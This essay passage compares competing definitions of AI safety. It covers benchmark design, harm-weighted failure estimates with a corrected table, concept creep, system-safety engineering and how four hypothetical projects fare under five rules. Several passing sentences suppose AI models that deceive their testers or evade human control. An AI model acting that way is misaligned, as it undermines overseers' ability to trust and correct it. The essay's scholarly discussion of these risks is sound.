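A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have almost no correlation with capability, but it would not measure safety either. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation can indicate a poor data set. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They reviewed 210 benchmarks, defining AI safety broadly as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and compared them with the methods safety engineers use to measure risk.

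Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81 percent, test only for known dangers in ways decided in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of a danger that researchers already expect. Five deal with well-documented failures of machine learning that safety evaluators seldom consider, and two look for dangers that nobody has anticipated. The last number is not surprising, since tests for unforeseen dangers are hard to design, but developers can easily raise a score on a fixed list by training the model on similar prompts. Only 72 of the benchmarks come with an explicit statement of what they miss.

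Most of the benchmarks also weight every failure equally. Yu and colleagues found that 166, or 79 percent, rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes. On such a benchmark, a model that explains how to make nerve gas once can get the same score as one that swears once. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale.

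A pass rate also says nothing about how often people ask for each kind of harmful content. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They illustrated it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and with a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The last column below shows what their formula gives for their figures.

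| Content | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, equivalent to about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These do not follow from their formula, and they put the two categories in the wrong order. Their general point still holds after the correction. The refusal rates all lie between 80 and 98 percent, but the expected number of failures differs by a factor of about 800. The estimate assumes that real queries resemble the benchmark prompts. It also leaves out how bad each failure would be, although one answer that encourages a suicide might matter more than a thousand crude stories.

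Yu and colleagues also recommend that evaluators relabel familiar machine learning problems, such as distribution shift and biased labels in training data, as safety concerns, because this would justify stricter standards and closer oversight. Ren and colleagues' results show a risk in doing so. In their preprint, ordinary accuracy had a 0.98 correlation with performance on ImageNet-A, a benchmark of unaltered photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. If ImageNet-A became a standard safety test, a company could present almost any improvement in image recognition as safety progress.

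## Competing proposals for what the label should cover

Researchers have proposed at least five rules for what counts as AI safety, and a project can qualify under one but not another. For example, Yu and colleagues want evaluators to call more machine learning problems safety problems, while Ren and colleagues want to reserve the term for goals that won't be met just by making models more capable.

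### How the engineers' definition widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes as its baseline a definition of safety that engineers used long before the word was applied to AI. Under this definition, a system is safe if it does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Nobody can remove all risk, so people in each industry have to judge how much is acceptable, depending on where and how the system operates. International standards for industrial electronics and for cars use this definition.

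The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against someone weaker. The word later spread to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or threatening someone online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also came to include milder behavior, such as a single unintentional act, which he calls vertical creep.

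Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of safety in AI has expanded horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages people because of their race. It has also expanded vertically, with a lower threshold for what counts as harm to health. Engineers used to concentrate on death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Some researchers now also test how chatbots affect people's moods and emotional wellbeing, and some safety benchmarks include offensive language. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this expansion to the technology, because older industrial systems did a fixed job in one place and could not hold personal conversations with millions of people.

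They expect engineers with a wider concept of safety to look for more kinds of harm and notice how one leads to another. They think the wider concept could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began writing them more than 60 years ago. When "safety" can mean several things, the writer of a safety case has to state which harms it covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

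The drawbacks of widening the label include quarrels among researchers and a field with too much to do. After Britain's 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, the director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US regulator of workplace safety responsible for workplace discrimination too. Fearnley and Habli add that treating safety and other good properties as one thing can hide trade-offs between them and make safety-washing easier. They take no position on whether the widening was good overall.

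Fearnley and Habli cite selected documents but don't measure how usage changed. They also compare two communities as much as two periods, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Many people in AI used "safety" to mean preventing extinction from the start, so for them bias was the later addition, while for an aircraft engineer both were new. Extinction fits the baseline better than Fearnley and Habli suggest, since death is clearly a harm to health. The worry that humanity might survive but lose the power to shape its own future is newer.

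### Any research that aims to reduce harm

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes the widest of the five rules, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy loss or misinformation qualifies on the same terms as work on terrorism or loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would accept this rule if asked, but that these researchers often speak and act as if the field were narrower.

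The rule still excludes research that isn't mainly about reducing harm, such as work on whether an agency has the right to let a machine decide something, which is about legitimacy, and work on what people are owed after a machine has wronged them, which is about justice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also exclude projects that use AI to improve people's lives and much of the debate over whether anyone can measure fairness, because they think safety research starts from an outcome that researchers already consider harmful and know how to detect. ETO's definition covers nearly the same research.

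They defend the rule by arguing that a definition of the field should, among other things, explain why accepted safety research belongs together. Philosophers who ask whether intelligent agents would seek power share almost no methods with engineers who detect unusual inputs, but both groups are trying to prevent harm.

The other purpose is to help reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One chooses projects only by how much harm it expects them to prevent, one considers only catastrophes, and one accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first community to do best, because it never has to turn down a promising project for being the wrong type.

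People worried about catastrophe may fear that their work would lose priority in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, because a community that chooses on merit would still put it first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't, in which case they think it should not come first.

This answer works for their imagined community, whose members can tell how much harm each project would prevent. Real funders often can't, and may pass over work on unfamiliar dangers because its benefits are hard to estimate. A separate field with its own money would protect that work from the comparison, but it would also protect bad projects.

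### A plural field that continues safety engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion from the history and present membership of the field. They argue against defining AI safety by existential risk because doing so may shut out researchers who came to safety from another direction, lead the public to think the field is only about extinction, and cause people who doubt the forecasts of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They do not want less research on existential risk, and think that people with other backgrounds might see it in a new way.

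They base their claim that the field continues older safety work on resemblances between the two. They mapped which words appear together in the papers' titles and abstracts and found four clusters. Besides the links to control theory and reliability engineering, they liken a cluster on people and society to public protection in aviation and medicine, and a cluster on adversarial attacks to cybersecurity. They even compare the simulators in which researchers train agents to flight simulators.

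They never state an exact rule, but their screening implies that a paper counts if it gives a safety motive and is useful beyond one specialized application.

Safety engineers have good grounds to question the resemblance, because much of the research in the review, especially on noisy data, is about reliability. A reliable machine does its intended job consistently but can still be dangerous. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could reply that unreliable machines do sometimes hurt people, and that including researchers in a field under a wide definition does not certify their results. Both points are fair, but when work qualifies for the label this easily, readers can infer little from it about whether a paper makes anyone safer.

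Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticize a stricter version of the engineering view, in which only research that uses engineering methods counts as AI safety. That version would exclude philosophical work on power-seeking machines and proposals to license large training runs. The criticism does not apply to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose review includes purely philosophical papers.

### Only goals that are separable from capabilities

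Ren and colleagues define AI safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from capabilities. They leave out other problems because they expect companies to solve them anyway, which is also the reason for their advice on benchmarks.

As a definition, however, this test can exclude work that most people would call safety research. If carmakers improved their brakes every time they made a faster car, brake quality would rise with speed, and brake research would fail the test.

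A defender could say that the rule is meant to identify neglected problems, and that neglect changes over time. That makes separability a good way to choose among safety projects, but a poor way to decide which projects are about safety.

### Only catastrophic risk from highly capable systems

Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect examples of other researchers who use the label only or mainly for catastrophic risks. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, described the main concern as autonomous machines much more intelligent than people, with goals that conflict with ours. In a 2024 paper, David Dalrymple and others described "the AI safety problem" as a threat to human survival or a permanent loss of human power.

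The size of the possible loss is one argument for a separate name. A more practical one is that no older profession deals with machines that escape human control, whereas discrimination lawyers, product engineers and computer security experts already deal with most other harms from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves acknowledge that harm from autonomous, agentic AI has no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

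Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that limiting the label to catastrophic risk separates research that belongs together. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and its methods do not depend on how large the harm is. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Under that limit, an experiment on such a model counts as safety research only if someone assumes that its lessons will carry over to more powerful systems. Two papers could report much the same experiments, and only the one written by people who already believed in the catastrophe would state this assumption and qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping.

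Their own rule has a similar weakness because it depends on researchers' aims. Someone who studies altered pictures out of curiosity can run the same experiments as someone who hopes to prevent crashes.

People who prefer the narrow rule could ask for evidence, such as results from a series of increasingly capable models, instead of a statement of belief. They also don't have to define the field by future systems. Silva and Oduro classified papers using a version of the rule that covers highly capable systems, including existing ones.

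Silva and Oduro use that version but reject what it implies. They claim that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as representing all of humanity. A numerical threshold, such as a number of deaths, would partly answer this objection because it would apply no matter who the victims were. But a threshold for single events would miss harm that reaches people one at a time, such as harm from bad medical decisions, even if the total was just as large.

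### The whole system in its setting

Safety engineers often start by asking whether a particular system is safe, and they don't think anyone can answer that by examining a model alone. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety depends on how the technical parts, the people who use them, the organization and the surroundings interact.

Dobbe relies on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who taught that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly while being used to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

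Dobbe was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote for governments. The report describes system safety engineering and its long use in aircraft and nuclear reactors, but its glossary defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that safety goals make sense only for a whole system, and that engineers have to work from those goals down to what the model must do. On this view, a claim that a model is safe is meaningless unless it specifies the setting in which the model is used.

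*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separately objects to treating alignment as safety. Engineers distinguish between a requirement, which states what people want a system to do, and a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may cause while doing it. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two meters per second squared. A car that cut in front of a motorcycle could meet the first requirement and violate the second.

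Khlaaf denies that alignment is part of safety. Human values are things people want, so Khlaaf regards alignment as a kind of requirement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead treat it as a central safety topic. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because people who work on alignment usually include not hurting bystanders among the human values they mean. Khlaaf is still right that even a system with good goals needs a separate search for the harm it could do, since writing down good values does not reveal how the system will fail.

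Khlaaf recommends that developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A self-driving car might be fit for highways in clear weather but not for city streets. Aviation authorities likewise approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than approving vehicles in general. The owner of a general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each intended use.

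In each assessment, engineers list the hazards, or conditions that can lead to harm, and rate each one by severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model producing biased text that harms some groups more than others, with "critical" severity and a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. But Khlaaf acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to work out such likelihoods, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

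*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes a practical danger of ignoring the setting. AI companies that want their models in military systems propose broad capability tests, which replace the established assessments that the armed forces rely on.

The main difficulty for the system rule is that some dangers remain whatever system the model is used in. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answered that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Cullen's answer seems right for a model that anyone can download, since no single organization controls the systems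 it is used in, and for a model that might deceive its testers.

Dobbe and Khlaaf could accept most of this. A tendency to deceive would be a hazard in almost any assessment, but finding no such tendency would not show that a hospital's use of the model was safe. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns the model, such as whether it can evade human control, from "downstream" safety, which concerns its use in a particular setting. Dobbe goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggesting that people should build something simpler for many critical uses.

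### Four projects under five rules

Four imaginary projects illustrate the differences. One team uses a constrained Markov decision process to train a warehouse robot to keep its average number of collisions below a limit, and tests it in a simulator. Another trains an image classifier to resist changes too small to see, and reports its accuracy on a standard set of photographs. Auditors compare how often a company's hiring model rejects qualified applicants from different groups. The last team develops a way to detect deception from a language model's internal activity.

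| Rule | Warehouse robot | Image classifier defense | Hiring audit | Deception detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to reduce harm | Yes | Yes, if preventing harm is the aim | Yes | Yes |
| Plural field | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Separable from capabilities | Probably | Depends on the models compared | Depends on the definition of fairness | Untested |
| Catastrophic risk only | No | No | No | Yes |
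| Whole system in its setting | Only as part of a wider assessment | Not without evidence about a real system | Yes, if it covers how the company uses the model | Only as part of a wider assessment |

Some of these verdicts follow from decisions researchers have already made. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted both constrained decision processes and defenses against attacks as AI safety, and the verdicts on the last three projects in the catastrophe row follow from Silva and Oduro's rules.

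The robot probably passes the separability test, because in Safety Gym the algorithms that ignored costs earned the most reward and exceeded the cost limit by the most. Getting better at the task did not make a robot safer. Safety engineers treat a simulator result as a starting point. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that relying only on constraints inside a learned model is dangerous, and recommends adding guarantees from control theory and fail-safes that take over when the model goes wrong.

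The image classifier defense has the weakest claim to the label. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings. Resisting an attack is security, and it becomes relevant to safety when a successful attack could hurt someone. Under the separability rule, whether the defense counts as safety depends on which classifiers the team compares, because Ren and colleagues found correlations with opposite signs in different sets of classifiers.

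Safety engineers disagree about whether the hiring audit counts as safety work. The baseline that Fearnley and Habli describe covers health, property and the environment, so discrimination was at most a secondary concern. Khlaaf treats biased output as a hazard like any other. A Dutch scandal that Dobbe recounts suggests that discrimination is hard to separate from the losses of life and property that engineers have always counted. Officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. As a result, many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes, and some people killed themselves.

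Dobbe would still want the auditors to do more than compare error rates. In predictive policing, developers can correct the bias in a model's predictions, but officers who already over-police some neighborhoods will keep making more arrests there, and those arrest records become training data for the next model. Likewise, a manager might overrule the hiring model mostly when it favors applicants from one group, and an audit of the model alone would miss this.

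The audit's result under the separability rule depends on how the auditors define fairness. Better predictions could eventually equalize error rates across groups, but they could not equalize the company's rejection rates, as with the lender's model. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention bias among the risks that safety research addresses, but their review would probably have excluded an audit useful only to one company.

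Only the deception detector passes the catastrophic rule. Nobody has established how far success at detecting deception rises with capability, because Ren and colleagues did not cover methods that look inside models.

### Whether the quarrel is about facts, values or a word

The disagreement over the image classifier defense is mostly factual, because evidence could largely settle it. If experiments showed that robust classifiers prevented crashes, Dobbe and Khlaaf would have reason to count the defense as AI safety. If years of experiments showed no effect, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would have less reason to fund the work as harm reduction. Whether a deception detector will still work on more capable models is also a factual question, and so is the probability of a catastrophe, though that is much harder to check.

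Values matter most for the hiring audit. Suppose everyone agrees that the model wrongly rejects twice as many qualified applicants from one group as from another. No experiment can show how to weigh this injustice against a small chance of a disaster. But people can also agree on how to weigh them and disagree only about what to call the injustice. Tasioulas, who runs an institute for ethics, complained about the summit that "safety" is the wrong word for human rights. Nothing in the complaint implies that human rights are unimportant.

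The disagreement over the warehouse robot is almost entirely about a word. Dobbe could agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about everything the controller does and every danger that remains. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still call the project safety research, and Dobbe would still deny that anyone had shown the robot to be safe. Both would be right, because "safety research" describes an aim and "safe" describes a result. Similarly, a chemist testing a new compound is doing medical research, even though nobody can yet call the compound a safe medicine. So one person can use Harding and Kirk-Giannini's rule to decide which papers belong at a safety conference, and the engineers' rule to judge what a company may claim about its product.

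Disputes about a word can still have large effects because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, the limits of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that AI companies combine their ethics and safety teams, and that safety funders consider work that never mentions catastrophe. Whether such mergers would reduce harm is again a factual question, and they offer arguments but no evidence from companies that have tried them.

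The rules also differ in how easily a researcher could satisfy them by relabeling a project. Under the rules based on harm, pluralism or catastrophe, a new sentence about the project's purpose may convince anyone who reads only the abstract. The other two rules require evidence that rewording can't supply. A researcher needs scores from many models to show that a goal is separable from capabilities, and a study of a system in use to show that the system is safe. This makes these rules harder to cheat, but they take much more work to apply.
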